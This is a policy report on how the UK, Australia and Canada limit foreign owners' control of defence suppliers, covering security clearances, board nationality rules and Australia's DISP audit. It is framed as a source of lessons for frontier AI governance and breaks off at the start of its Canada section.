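# How the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada insulate foreign-owned defence firms, and what this offers frontier AI governance

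## What it means to insulate a defence firm from its foreign owner

Governments often buy military equipment and services from foreign-owned companies. The United Kingdom, Australia and Canada all do so, and each has ways to limit what a foreign owner can decide, see or sell. Insulation means any arrangement that stops an owner from using some of the powers that ownership normally gives. It may be a condition of a security clearance, a promise a buyer makes so that a takeover can go ahead, a ring-fenced subsidiary, or a special share held by the state. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, may also serve governments that have no authority over their parent companies.

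Thales UK is a clear example in defence. It belongs to the French group Thales, which has the French state as one of its two largest shareholders, and it makes the sonar and periscopes for the submarines that will carry Britain's nuclear weapons. According to the British government's announcement, *330 million sonar contract for dreadnought submarines*, the sonar work is in Somerset and Stockport, the periscope work is in Govan, and the firm has had a part in the deterrent since the first patrols in 1969. The Royal Navy's *£330m 'eyes and ears' ordered for Dreadnought submarines* (2020) reports that all four boats of the new Dreadnought class will have the equipment. Thales UK also maintains sonar already at sea, as part of a Royal Navy programme that keeps the sensors working around the clock, according to ASDNews' *Marshall Wins 14 Year Contract from Thales to Produce Sonar* (2025).

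A navy that knew exactly how well those sensors detect sound would know a lot about how to hide from them. British ministers therefore have reasons to care what the parent company could do, even though France is an ally and they call the firm a trusted partner.

The obvious risk of foreign ownership is leaked information. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance for UK Defence Suppliers* (2023) lists the possible consequences of leaked classified material, from disrupted military operations and damaged relations with friendly governments to widespread loss of life.

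A country can lose a defence supplier without any spying. A foreign owner might close a plant because it loses money, move the engineers abroad, or sell the business to a buyer the government trusts less. A submarine's sonar needs upkeep for the decades the boat is in service, so a purely commercial decision in another country can leave a navy without a supplier. American policy treats this as a separate danger. The US Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program* (2014) manual is meant to stop foreign interests from harming the performance of classified contracts, as well as from seeing secrets or undermining export controls.

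Governments also fear that an owner will act for a foreign state that holds shares in it, has legal power over it or pressures it informally. The British House of Commons Defence Committee set up an inquiry partly to examine owners with links to states that might have "ulterior motives" (UK Parliament, *Foreign Involvement in the Defence Supply Chain*). Its February 2021 report, summarised in WiredGov's *Foreign Involvement in the Defence Supply Chain*, warned that British technology could end up helping a potentially hostile military. The committee wanted ministers to publish a list of friendly countries and bar investors from all others. Such a list would deal with the worst owners but would do little to stop an owner from a friendly country closing a factory.

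### What an owner can ordinarily do

An owner exercises most of its power through the board. Shareholders elect the directors, who appoint managers and approve budgets, and a shareholder with enough votes can replace a director who resists. Removing a director takes an ordinary resolution, a vote of more than 50%, according to the law firm RWK Goodman's *A company's statutory right to remove a director* (2018).

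In Britain, section 168 of the *Companies Act 2006* lets a company's shareholders remove a director by ordinary resolution before the term of office ends, whatever the company has agreed with that director. The company must send the director notice of the vote, circulate a written defence if the director asks, and let the director speak at the meeting. The director may also be owed compensation, but none of these protections prevents the removal.

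Rights attached to shares can protect a director from removal. An article on the legal site Mondaq describes a company whose articles of association give a director's own shares three votes each, so a director with a large enough holding can defeat any resolution for removal. This matters for insulation because a contract alone cannot give a director the same protection.

Australian law on removing directors differs between public and proprietary (closely held) companies. Members of a public company can remove a director by resolution despite anything in the constitution or an agreement among the members, under section 203D of the Corporations Act (AustLII, *Resolution for removal of director*). They must give two months' notice, and if the director represents particular shareholders, the removal takes effect only once a replacement has been appointed. Members of a proprietary company can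 also remove directors by resolution, but *Resignation or removal of a director*, a guide from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, notes that the company may replace this default with its own rules. A proprietary subsidiary could therefore, in principle, protect a security-minded director in its constitution. However, an owner with all the shares can ordinarily rewrite the constitution, so the protection holds only if something prevents the owner from doing so.

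Canadian shareholders have the same basic right to remove directors under section 109 of the *Canada Business Corporations Act* (1985), with one exception that a government might find useful. If a class of shares has the exclusive right to elect a director, only the holders of that class can vote the director out. But section 146 gives an owner of all the shares a stronger power than removal. By written declaration, the owner can take over some or all of the directors' powers to manage the company, along with the duties and liabilities that go with them. The board stays in place "despite its lack of power", in the words of a paper by Canada's Parliamentary Research Branch. A government that bargained for trusted directors but did not guard against such a declaration could therefore find them still in office but unable to make decisions.

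An owner's other powers mostly follow from control of the board. A parent can set the subsidiary's budget and withhold money from a product line it dislikes. It can ask for accounts, forecasts and technical reports, though in many corporate groups it can already see most of this because the subsidiary works on the parent's networks. It can usually sell its shares without the directors' consent, and it can vote to wind the company up.

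Directors, however, owe a duty to the company itself. Section 181 of Australia's Corporations Act, reprinted in Thomson Reuters' *Corporations Legislation 2014*, requires them to act in good faith in the best interests of the corporation and for a proper purpose. British and Canadian law impose similar duties. A director who helped the parent and caused the subsidiary to lose its defence contracts as a result might well be in breach.

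This duty gives the state only weak protection, though, because directors owe it to the company and must consider national security only as far as the company's own interests require. When one shareholder owns everything, the company's interests and the owner's are hard to tell apart, and the owner is best placed to complain of a breach but would be the one that had asked for it. In Australia, section 187 (reproduced by AustLII) allows the constitution of a wholly owned subsidiary to authorise its directors to act in the best interests of the holding company, as long as they act in good faith and the subsidiary stays solvent. A host government that relies on directors therefore has to place a further obligation on them and protect them from dismissal for meeting it.

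### Power that nobody has used

Officials describe a company as being under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign interest has the power, used or not, to direct its affairs in ways that could harm national security. The official definitions share much of their wording. The UK Ministry of Defence considers a supplier to be under FOCI when a foreign interest can direct or decide matters affecting its management or operations, "directly or indirectly and whether exercised or not", in a way that may be contrary to Britain's national security interests. The Australian Department of Defence's *Foreign Ownership Control and Influence (FOCI)* also includes power "whether or not exercised". In the US federal regulations, eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* likewise includes a foreign interest that is not using its power but could.

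The definitions differ in the harms they cover. The American one covers unauthorised access to classified information and damage to classified contracts. The Australian one covers both and adds anything else contrary to national security, while the British one refers to national security without mentioning secrets. The British wording therefore easily covers a parent company's decision to move an unclassified but vital production line abroad, which the American wording covers only awkwardly.

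An owner with a spotless record can still put a company under FOCI, because FOCI includes power that the owner has not used. Officials still consider the record alongside other factors. British assessors look for evidence of espionage against the United Kingdom and unauthorised technology transfer, and they consider the sensitivity of the material, the extent of foreign control, and any foreign government stake. An assurance of good intentions does not reduce the owner's power, so an insulating arrangement has to transfer some of the owner's rights to other people or restrict the owner's use of them.

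Foreign influence can also come from sources other than shares. Australian firms that apply to join the defence department's security programme must declare foreign directors, shareholders, revenue and investments, as well as agreements with foreign persons. A lender that can call in a loan, or a customer that provides most of the income, may have more influence than a shareholder with a tenth of the stock. American remedies for this kind of influence are financial as often as they are changes to how the company is governed. The company renegotiates the loan, repays the debt or finds other customers.

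### Where a government can act

A government can intervene when it decides who may hold its secrets, when it decides whether a takeover may proceed, or through rights it holds in the company itself.

A company or site may hold classified material only if the government grants it a facility security clearance (FSC). British officials long called the cleared sites "List X". The government can attach conditions about ownership and management to the clearance. Britain, for example, requires that at least half of a cleared supplier's board be British nationals resident in the country. The UK Ministry of Defence repeats its checks if the supplier's ownership or executive board changes. A supplier that fails to maintain its security can lose the contract and the clearance, and may face prosecution.

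The threat of losing a clearance influences a company only if it wants classified work, so it has no force against a firm without classified contracts. To close this gap, the American government proposed a rule in May 2026 that would extend disclosure of foreign ownership, and measures to contain it, to unclassified defence contracts worth more than $5 million, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The threat is also clumsy against a sole supplier. If the Ministry of Defence withdrew the clearance of the only firm able to maintain a submarine's sonar, it would harm the navy as well as the firm's owner.

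Takeovers fall under investment screening, a government's legal power to review, condition, block or undo foreign investment. In Britain, this overlaps with the clearance system, because companies with an FSC count as critical suppliers to government under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. Because the buyer wants the deal to close, ministers have strong leverage for a few months. They can ask for undertakings, which are binding promises the buyer makes so that the takeover can proceed. These can cover much more than the handling of secrets. For example, a buyer might agree to keep a factory open, or to put sensitive contracts in a SecureCo, a separate subsidiary with its own protected board.

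However, screening normally needs a transaction. Ministers may never get a chance to bargain with an owner that bought the company decades ago, or one whose government has since turned unfriendly. The American rules in the eCFR keep takeover review separate from clearance review for similar practical reasons. When a foreign buyer wants to acquire a cleared firm, the two reviews run in parallel but have different timetables and considerations.

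The state can hold rights of its own that do not depend on a contract or a bid. The usual form is the special share, or golden share, which gives the state specified vetoes or other rights regardless of its economic stake. A state may also have the right to appoint a government director to the board. These rights operate through company law, which also gives the owner its power. The definition in eCFR's *Control*, part of the American takeover regulations, lists a special share alongside majority ownership and board seats as a means of controlling a company. The drawback is that someone must have put these rights in place, and a foreign owner has little reason to grant them later.

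### The American ladder

The United States is a useful benchmark because it grades its arrangements by how much power the foreign owner gives up. The table follows *Mitigation Agreements*, a guide from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which clears contractors for classified work.

| Arrangement | Foreign owner's position | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Too few votes to elect a director, as with a 10% holding | The board certifies that the owner will have no access to secrets |
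| Security control agreement | No control, but a right to a board seat, as with 25% | At least one outside director joins the board |
| Special security agreement | Effective ownership or control | The owner keeps a minority voice on the board |
| Proxy agreement or voting trust | Effective ownership or control | Three approved US citizens vote the owner's shares |

Under a special security agreement, outside directors must outnumber inside directors, according to the US Department of Defense manual. Inside directors represent the owner, while outside directors have no prior ties to the owner and serve to protect security interests. The owner still has a say in business matters, and the company may need a separate official finding before it can access top secret and other specially protected material.

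A proxy agreement removes that restriction because it removes the owner from management. The proxy holders sit on the board and act as if they were the shareholders, and the company must be able to run as an independent business. A voting trust is nearly identical, except that legal title to the shares passes to the trustees. Even then, the owner's approval is still needed for a sale of substantial assets, a pledge of the stock, a merger, dissolution or a bankruptcy filing. The owner can block these steps but, as the guide is worded, cannot order the proxy holders to take them.

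## The British rule on directors of cleared suppliers

Britain has no published equivalent of the American ladder. The UK Ministry of Defence requires at least 50% of directors to be British at every supplier that holds an FSC, whether foreigners own all of the company or none of it. Officials can ask for more, but the published policy does not link any extra demand to the size of the foreign stake.

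The latest version of the policy appears to be 1.4, from March 2024. The Ministry of Defence's *Industry Security Notice (ISN)* (2010) page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still lists the 2023 notice on the policy and no replacement.

### How a site gets its clearance

A clearance covers a single site, so a large supplier may need several. A site needs one if it will hold British material classified SECRET or above, or a foreign partner's material classified CONFIDENTIAL or above.

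A supplier cannot apply for clearance by itself. It needs a sponsor with classified work to offer, such as a British government department, NATO, or a foreign government that has a security agreement with the UK. A cleared company can also sponsor a subcontractor if the government agrees. A foreign group that buys a British engineering firm therefore cannot seek access to secrets without a sponsor. Firms can bid for classified work without a clearance, and officials must not favour bidders that already have one. However, the winner cannot get the contract until its site is cleared.

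The Ministry of Defence's Industry Security Assurance Centre (ISAC) can grant provisional clearance, after background checks, to bidders that need classified material on their premises just to prepare a tender. But under the ministry's *Subcontracting or Collaborating on Classified MOD Programmes* (2026), a supplier must not release SECRET material to a subcontractor's British site that has only provisional clearance.

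The winning bidder fills in a form, and ISAC asks outside organisations about the bidder's competence and reliability. The current policy does not name these organisations. The older List X rules, in the UK government's *Industrial Security* (2018), named the Security Service (MI5), the tax and customs authority, and the export control office. Under those rules, if a company had foreign owners or directors, officials might also need to consult the security authorities of the countries concerned.

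An ISAC adviser then reviews the site's physical security, management structure and procedures, and the supplier pays for any improvements. Once these are in place, ISAC confirms the clearance in writing and informs the local police. If the checks raise concerns about the company or a director, ISAC assesses the risk and records the reasons for its decision. It may refuse a clearance without telling the supplier why.

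The contract adds legal obligations through a security aspects letter, which tells the supplier which parts of the work are classified. The supplier must confirm in writing that it will comply. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Industry Security Assurance Centre* page, this letter is the legal basis for prosecuting a contractor under the Official Secrets Act.

ISAC returns every two years to sites that hold material up to SECRET, and every year to those with TOP SECRET material. Between visits it relies on the supplier to report changes immediately, and in advance where possible. The supplier must report:

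- any change to the board
- any foreign acquisition that brings one foreign interest to 5% or more of the company's stock
- the appointment of a non-British person who could influence which staff work on classified contracts
- any plan to close a cleared site

The 5% figure triggers a report but does not cap foreign ownership. If the company is sold, its government contracts pass to the new owner only once officials are satisfied that the owner will protect the classified material. This gives officials some leverage over a sale, but they have much less over a closure because the policy gives them no power to keep the site open. The supplier reports a closure so that officials can arrange the disposal of classified material.

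### The people responsible for security

One director must serve as the board-level contact for security. This person must be British and pass national security vetting, the government's background check on individuals. Dual nationals qualify, subject to any restrictions. A facility security controller runs day-to-day security at the site, and a personnel security controller decides which employees to put forward for vetting. Both must be British and vetted, and one person can do both jobs.

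The people in these posts manage the routine handling of secrets, and the government has checked them. But the company still chooses them, and the whole board remains contractually responsible for security.

The parent's staff count as foreign visitors. An engineer from a French parent who needs to see protectively marked information at a cleared British site must have a French security clearance, confirmed through official channels. The ministry's visits office must then approve the trip, normally with 20 working days' notice. The 2018 rules also let the parent transfer only a "manageable number" of foreign nationals to its British subsidiary, and officials had to approve that number. This limit does not appear in the eligibility criteria or the foreign ownership section of the current policy.

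### How officials judge foreign control

When ISAC decides whether a supplier is under FOCI, it reviews factors ranging from espionage to foreign government stakes. These factors are almost unchanged from the 2018 rules. They have no published weights or scores, and none concerns whether the British directors are independent of the owner.

A broader test comes closer to that question. ISAC must assess the "composition and acceptability" of the directors to ensure that neither the non-British directors nor the owner can exert FOCI within the company. Read strictly, this would let officials reject a board of British directors who simply do what the owner wants. The test may be the strongest part of the British system, but the ministry has not published what makes a director unacceptable.

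### The 50% rule

The eligibility criteria require at least 50% of "the Board of Directors or UK Management Board" to be British nationals who legally reside in the UK. Dual nationals again qualify, subject to any restrictions. If the board is split evenly between British and foreign directors, the chair must be British and have a casting vote. The ministry may require a British majority where contracts concern critical national infrastructure, or where the site must hold particularly large quantities of classified material.

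The policy's section on foreign ownership repeats the 50% minimum as a way to reduce the risk of FOCI. But British-owned suppliers must meet the same minimum, so a foreign owner faces no additional board requirement unless officials ask for one.

The reference to a "UK Management Board" could weaken the rule. A management board normally has only the powers that the company's directors delegate to it and can take back. On a literal reading, a company could satisfy the quota with a half-British management board while foreigners held most seats on the board of directors above it. ISAC might well object to this arrangement under its broader test. The 2018 rules left less room for it, because they applied the quota to directors with voting or decision-making rights.

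The 2018 rules required a British chair on an evenly split board but did not mention a casting vote. Under ordinary company law a tied motion fails unless someone has a casting vote, so the British half of a board could already block a proposal by voting together. With the casting vote, they can also pass a proposal, such as extra spending on security that the parent opposes.

### A contested vote on a six-member board

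Suppose a foreign group owns all of a British radar maker. The board has three British directors, including the chair, and three foreign directors. The parent wants to close the British test site and move its unclassified work to a plant in the parent's own country. The foreign directors vote for the plan. The table shows how the result depends on the British directors, and includes a board with a British majority for comparison.

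| Board | British directors who support the plan | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three British, three foreign | None | 3–3 | The chair's casting vote defeats the plan |
| Three British, three foreign | One | 4–2 | The plan passes |
| Four British, two foreign | One | 3–3 | The plan fails unless the company's articles give a supporter the casting vote |
| Four British, two foreign | Two | 4–2 | The plan passes |

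On the evenly split board, the parent needs only one British director's vote to pass the plan. If a British director missed the meeting, it might need none, because the plan would then pass by three votes to two. The quota governs who sits on the board and does not require a minimum number of British directors at a meeting.

If all three British directors continue to oppose the closure, the parent can replace them. As sole shareholder, it can remove one by ordinary resolution and appoint another Briton, resident in the UK, who thinks the closure makes sense. If it removes the chair, another British director takes over that role. The board still has three British members and three foreign ones, but the plan now passes by four votes to two. If the parent replaces all three opponents with Britons who agree with it, the vote is unanimous.

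Nobody in this example has broken the law or the quota. The new director need not be disloyal to Britain either, since the test site may really be losing money. The supplier reports the change and ISAC repeats its checks, but the new director meets the published requirements on nationality and residence. No shares have changed hands, so ministers have no takeover to review under the National Security and Investment Act. ISAC could still decide that the new board leaves the owner with too much influence. Its main sanction would be to withdraw the clearance, but the navy could then lose its radar supplier.

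### What the quota secures

The quota helps the government because directors who live in Britain are within reach of its police and courts. Officials can also presumably check their backgrounds more easily than those of directors who have always lived abroad. But the eligibility criteria require formal vetting only for the board-level contact, not for the other British directors.

This protects against leaks. If the parent ordered the company to send secret radar data to its headquarters, any director who helped could face prosecution under the Official Secrets Act or the National Security Act. A British director living in Britain would have a strong personal reason to refuse, and the parent would struggle to punish the refusal without drawing official attention.

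The quota protects secrets much better than it protects supply, because closing a test site, cutting a research budget or declining to bid for the next contract is not normally a crime. A British director therefore has no comparable reason to resist the owner on these decisions, and may depend on the owner for a job.

The quota also does not make directors independent. A Briton who has spent a whole career with the foreign parent can count towards the British half, but could not serve as an outside director under an American special security agreement. An owner that can choose from millions of eligible Britons keeps most of its power to direct the company, although the ministry presents the quota as a way to reduce FOCI.

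### The boards of Thales UK and Leonardo UK

Thales UK has more British directors than the quota requires. Before July 2025 it had six directors, all British and resident in the UK, according to its entry in the public company register, Companies House's *Company Overview for THALES UK LIMITED (00868273)*. That July, Thierry Gentgen, a French national who lives in France, replaced one of them, according to the company-data site Endole's *Thales UK Limited*. In September, one British director replaced another, leaving five British directors and one French.

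All six hold executive posts. A Thales brochure on its British leadership (2025) lists them as the chief executive, the heads of operations, finance and technology, and the vice-presidents for human resources and legal affairs. Gentgen, the finance chief, has worked for the group for more than 30 years. The board easily meets a 50% test, yet none of its members would count as an outside director in the American sense. In Australia, by contrast, the group has a non-executive chair, Duncan Lewis, who once ran the country's domestic security service, according to Thales Australia's *Board of Directors and Executive Leadership* (2026).

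Leonardo UK, the British arm of the Italian defence group Leonardo, is closer to the minimum. Companies House's *Company Overview for LEONARDO UK LTD (02426132)*, which reflects the board before March 2025, lists nine directors. Five are British and live in the UK. The other four are Italian and live in Italy, and three of them give the parent company's offices as their address.

One British resignation leaves a five-to-four board evenly split, as happened for 11 days in 2025. According to Endole's *Leonardo UK Ltd*, Adam Clarke, a British director, left on 28 February, and Nigel Colman, also British, joined on 11 March. In between, the board had four British directors and four Italians. On a cleared supplier's board, a British chair's casting vote would have settled any tie.

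Leonardo UK's chair has also been its chief executive. Leonardo's *Company Update* (2023) reports that when Norman Bone left both jobs in January 2023, Clive Higgins, the director of government affairs, took them over while the company considered outside candidates. The ministry's rule allows one person to hold both jobs, so the executive who runs the business for its foreign owner can also hold the casting vote meant to protect Britain.

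A smaller board leaves less room for foreign directors. Airbus Defence and Space's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 lists three directors but not their nationalities, and names the Ministry of Defence among the company's main customers. A three-member board would need two Britons to meet the quota, because one would be only a third of the board. The directors state that they acted to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, which in a wholly owned subsidiary means the parent company.

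None of these documents shows whether the quota shaped the boards. The ministry treats a supplier's FSC status as sensitive because publicity could draw attackers to the site. Suppliers may disclose it only to government personnel and other cleared suppliers, and must leave it out of job advertisements. Outsiders can look up directors' nationalities at Companies House, but public records don't show which sites are cleared, where the ministry has insisted on a British majority, or whether it has ever rejected a British director as too close to the owner.

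## Australia's ownership checks in the Defence Industry Security Program

Defence suppliers in Australia join the Defence Industry Security Program (DISP), and officials judge each supplier's ownership case by case. Australia's published rules do not require any share of a supplier's board to be Australian. The rules are in Control 16.1 of the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Industry Security Program* policy. The current version dates from January 2026, but the last substantial changes came in September 2024.

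### Who must join

A company must join if it:

- needs access to material classified PROTECTED, the level below SECRET, or higher
- supplies, maintains, stores or transports weapons or explosives
- provides security services at defence bases or facilities
- belongs to the approved community under Australia's defence trade treaty with the United States
- has a defence contract that requires membership, which can also be a condition of approval for a foreign investment

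A company is exempt if its staff handle classified material only on defence sites and defence computers, or if Australia recognises its accreditation under an agreement with another government.

The program therefore covers companies that need no facility security clearance in Britain, such as a haulier that moves munitions but holds no secrets. It is also open to applications from any Australian business, whereas a British supplier needs a sponsor with classified work to offer. Until April 2019, applicants to the program needed a defence contract first, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Defence's Contract Administration* (2021).

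Membership has four levels, which follow the government's security classifications. The table also shows the vetting a company's security officer needs. Baseline is the lowest grade of vetting, followed by Negative Vetting 1 and 2.

| Level | Highest classification | Security officer's clearance | Staff clearances the officer can sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | OFFICIAL: Sensitive | Baseline | None |
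| 1 | PROTECTED | Negative Vetting 1 | Baseline |
| 2 | SECRET | Negative Vetting 1 | Up to Negative Vetting 1 |
| 3 | TOP SECRET | Negative Vetting 2 | Up to Negative Vetting 2 |

A company chooses a level in each of four domains: governance, personnel, physical security, and information and cyber security. A consultancy whose staff read SECRET files only at a client's office might want level 2 for personnel and entry level for its own premises. A company's governance level must match the highest of its other three, so the consultancy would also need level 2 for governance.

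### An application from a foreign-owned company

Suppose a German group wholly owns an Adelaide company that wants to repair warship radars, which requires SECRET drawings. The parent cannot apply to the program, because only businesses registered in Australia are eligible. The subsidiary must be solvent, name its security staff and justify the membership level it wants. It also needs an email address that begins with "DISP@", on a system hosted in Australia.

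It then fills in a FOCI declaration on the department's website. According to the Department of Defence's *How to Complete a DISP Membership Application* (2025), the company must declare:

- foreign holdings that together reach 20%, and those of two or more holders that reach 40%
- any other foreign interest that amounts to control or influence
- foreign directors, executives and senior managers
- any foreign power over who gets these posts and how long they keep them
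- any position that its directors or managers hold with a foreign entity, including consultancy
- foreign agreements worth at least 20% of the past year's revenue, and foreign agreements that involve no money

Small stakes count towards the total, so four foreign shareholders with 5% each reach the 20% mark. An earlier version of the Department of Defence's *Foreign Ownership Control and Influence* declaration also required companies to declare foreign debts above 20% of their net worth and any single foreign source that provided at least 20% of their revenue. These percentages determine what a company must declare and do not cap foreign ownership.

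Two of the questions concern whether directors are independent of the owner, a factor missing from Britain's published list of FOCI factors. The Adelaide company would have to declare that its parent can appoint and dismiss its directors, and to name any Australian director who also holds a post at the German headquarters. Dual citizens count as foreign persons in the declaration, whereas in Britain they normally count towards the British half of the board.

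The Australian Department of Defence assesses the application with help from other agencies, such as the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation, the domestic security service. Members receive a FOCI rating. The department says contract managers can obtain a member's rating through a security contact to help them judge the risk of buying from that company. It has not published the rating's scale or how officials weigh applicants' answers.

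It is also unclear how reliably the rating reaches the people who need it. The department's fact sheet directs them to a database that, according to the Australian National Audit Office, went out of use in 2020. Under the current control, officials tell contract managers a company's membership status and levels. The control's public text mentions FOCI "checks" but no rating.

The Assistant Secretary Defence Industry Security, a senior official, normally makes the final decision. The department can refuse a company that fails the eligibility and suitability criteria, or one whose membership it thinks would be against its own interest or the national interest. The department says most applications take 90 to 180 days.

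The Department of Defence's *Applying for DISP Membership* (2025) lists meeting its FOCI requirements as a condition of entry, but the public control does not set out those requirements. The control's definition of FOCI covers any company with a foreign parent because, unlike the definition in the department's fact sheet, it does not mention harm to national security. FOCI alone cannot disqualify a company, because the department has admitted the Australian subsidiaries of the French shipbuilder Naval Group and the German arms maker Rheinmetall. The decision on FOCI depends on how much risk officials see in the owner's power, and the department has not published how they assess that risk.

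### When the owner changes

If the German group sells the company, the company must report the change. The department then carries out a new FOCI assessment, according to *DISP membership*, a guide for investors from the law firm MinterEllison (Brennan and Dorman, 2026). The control gives companies 14 business days to report a new security officer but sets no deadline for reporting a new owner.

The department's contracts may give it more power over a sale than the program does. Brennan and Dorman write that existing contracts are highly likely to require the department's written consent to a sale, and often let the department terminate them if the company does not get that consent. A member without a defence contract is not bound by such terms, so the department's main remedy under the program would be to reconsider the membership.

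### The chief security officer and the board

Every member must have a chief security officer who is a director or senior executive with enough authority to set policy and direct resources. The officer must be able to obtain a security clearance that matches the company's membership level. The control calls for Australian citizens in the security posts, and Brennan and Dorman note that clearances require citizenship, with very limited exceptions.

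The control has no nationality rule for the rest of the board. Ordinary company law adds only a residence requirement, which citizens of any country can meet. Under section 201A of the Corporations Act, a proprietary company needs at least one director who ordinarily lives in Australia, and a public company needs at least three directors, two of whom ordinarily live there.

The Adelaide company could therefore meet every published minimum on who runs it by having a German citizen who lives in the city as its only director and its Australian head of operations as chief security officer. The department could still use its discretion to refuse the company membership because of the parent's influence.

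The chief security officer is in a weaker position than the British directors on a cleared supplier's board. An officer who is not a director has no vote on the board, and the owner can have them replaced. The company must tell the department about the replacement but does not need its prior consent. The company must fill the post with someone who can get a clearance, so the parent cannot leave it empty or give it to one of its German managers.

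### What the department can ask a company to change

A company that doesn't meet the security standards may have to go through a remediation programme before it can join. The department can also admit a company at a lower level than it applied for, so that it can't access the most sensitive material. Contract managers can then add their own requirements. A defence official described the program as a "floor" at a hearing reported in the Parliament of Australia's *Review of the contract administration of the DISP*.

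None of these measures is specific to foreign ownership. The public version of the control does not mention outside directors, proxy holders or a ban on sharing classified files with a parent company. Officials may well negotiate such terms, since a company that wants defence work has good reason to accept them. They may also have a fuller list of measures, because the department removes classified content from the public version. Similar conditions appear in takeover approvals. The law firm Holding Redlich understands that the South Korean group Hanwha accepted restrictions on board appointments to get approval for its stake in the shipbuilder Austal.

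The Department of Home Affairs has published a repeatable method for judging foreign influence. Organisations can use it to assess the foreign technology vendors in their supply chains and choose measures that match the risk. The method is for technology buyers, though, and does not explain how a DISP member gets its rating.

### Sanctions and the right to reply

When a member breaks the rules, the department first tries to settle the matter informally. It can then give formal advice, order specific changes, demand extra reports or enforce the terms of a contract. It can also act on the membership itself:

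- A limit restricts an applicant to a specified level.
- A downgrade lowers a member's level in one or more domains and revokes the accreditations that went with the old level.
- A suspension blocks new contracts that require membership, and may affect existing ones, until the member fixes the problem.
- A termination ends all work that requires membership.

A company that loses its membership can no longer receive classified material or sponsor staff clearances, and its security officers lose their own defence-sponsored clearances. Before officials limit, downgrade, suspend or terminate a membership, they must consult the managers of the company's contracts. This gives managers who depend on a sole supplier a chance to explain the effects of losing it.

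The company has a right to procedural fairness. Before a final decision against it, including a refusal, it must have a reasonable opportunity to respond in writing, and it can ask for a review afterwards. British officials, by contrast, may refuse a clearance without giving the supplier a reason. The Australian control does not say how much officials must disclose about their concern, and a company told only that its owner poses a risk would struggle to write a useful reply.

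### The 2021 audit

The Auditor-General published an audit of the program in September 2021, as Report No. 4 of 2021–22. The auditors reviewed policies and records, spoke to officials and industry groups, and analysed the department's data. They also planned to test a statistically valid sample of contracts that required DISP membership, but the department had no complete list of which of its 16,503 active contracts, worth A$202.4 billion in total, did so.

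The auditors looked instead at four contracts they knew from earlier audits, all of which required membership. Naval Group and Rheinmetall had been members since the day they signed or a few days after. Luerssen Australia, the German-owned builder of the navy's new patrol vessels, became a member almost three and a half years after signing. Austal had joined in 2001, but its membership had lapsed and officials were still processing its new application. Four contracts are too few to show how common such gaps were, but some of the department's most prominent suppliers held them.

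In 2019 the department's staff reviewed 131 unfinished applications and found 13 companies that had contracts for work classified SECRET or above but were not members of the program. Nine were still working under those contracts and had been for between 16 months and five and a half years, possibly longer in one case. By June 2021 one of the nine had become a member and five had not applied. The department had imposed no penalties, and the auditors found no evidence that it had assessed the risk from what these companies had seen.

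Part of the problem was a lack of staff. Six public servants and 12 contractors ran the program in 2019–20, just after ministers opened it to all Australian businesses. The first 219 memberships under the new rules took an average of 198 days. In January 2021, 873 of 1,092 applications were still pending. Of those applicants, 419 already had defence contracts, worth A$22 billion in all, though not all of these contracts required membership.

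Checks on existing members were also limited. By June 2021 officials had completed in-depth reviews of four companies out of more than 650. Only one of the four agreed to fix every problem the reviewers raised.

The auditors did not examine how officials decide whether to grant membership, so their report cannot show whether the ownership judgments were sound, but it does contain two warning signs. In February 2021 the department rated its own FOCI work as a "developing capability" that still needed a process for escalating risks and a system for reassessing members. When the auditors asked for two years of records, including forms on changes of foreign ownership, officials said producing them would probably take weeks because they would have to check thousands of documents by hand. The department was therefore unlikely to notice quickly if a risky investor was buying into several of its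 suppliers.

Overall, the auditors judged the department's administration of the program's contract requirements "partially effective". They made six recommendations, and the department agreed to all of them.

### What has changed since

A parliamentary committee followed up with an inquiry, holding one public hearing in December 2022, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction* to the report. It published its findings in June 2023. By then the program had more than 80 staff. Officials said they had largely cleared the backlog and were finishing most applications for the two lowest levels within three months, though applications for SECRET and above still took six to 12 months. They were also reviewing about 500 members a year in more depth and auditing another 20 to 30. They expected to start removing persistent offenders that month.

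The department still could not identify every contract that required membership. Officials blamed old contracts and said mandatory checks on new ones would stop the problem growing. The committee accepted that the department had made progress but called the number of companies doing secret work without membership "disturbingly high". It asked for a progress report within six months. It also asked for estimates within a year of how many contracts required membership and how many had lacked the clause, along with test results from a statistically reliable sample, which the auditors had been unable to draw.

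The program has more than 1,400 member companies, according to the Department of Defence's brochure *Defence Industry Security Program* (2025). The department launched an online portal for applications in December 2023 and now has a written procedure for escalating breaches. Contract managers must tell the program's staff when they hire a company that needs membership, and the staff must tell them if that company breaks the rules. These changes deal with most of the auditors' complaints about administration, but a foreign owner still can't learn from them what it would have to give up to satisfy the department.

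### Flexibility and unpredictability

Brennan and Dorman write that the program can be "opaque" for newcomers, and they advise foreign investors to work out early what structural arrangements they may need. Astris Law, another law firm, likewise tells companies to plan their capital structure before they enter the defence market, because control and influence depend on more than shareholding percentages. Law firms sell advice on this problem, so they have some reason to stress it. The companies and industry groups quoted in the committee's report complained mainly about poor training and inexperienced officials, and all of them considered the program essential.

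Defence officials told the committee that extra requirements should reflect each project's risks. They also said they try hard to fix breaches before expelling a company, because membership protects companies. These are good reasons for treating companies differently, but they do not explain why the department does not disclose its ownership criteria.

One possible reason is that owners would design their companies around any published threshold, as they can with Britain's quota. Australian officials can treat a board as foreign-controlled if its local directors answer to the parent, and can accept a mostly foreign board if other safeguards satisfy them.

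The drawback is that a foreign investor cannot tell in advance which concessions would be enough, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat similar owners alike. The department could be more open and still keep its discretion. American officials publish a graded list of arrangements and still decide which one a particular company needs. If Australia did the same, an investor would at least know what the department might ask for before buying the company.

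## Canada's ownership evaluations and the exclusion of parent companies

Canada has standard forms for one remedy for foreign ownership, parent exclusion, though it publishes no graduated list of remedies. Under parent exclusion, a subsidiary can keep classified files on its premises while its parent company formally gives up access to them. The arrangement is part of the Contract Security Program, which screens companies for sensitive government contracts, military and civilian. The federal purchasing department, Public Services and Procurement Canada, runs the program. In Britain and Australia, the defence ministry does the equivalent work.

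### Clearances and how long they last

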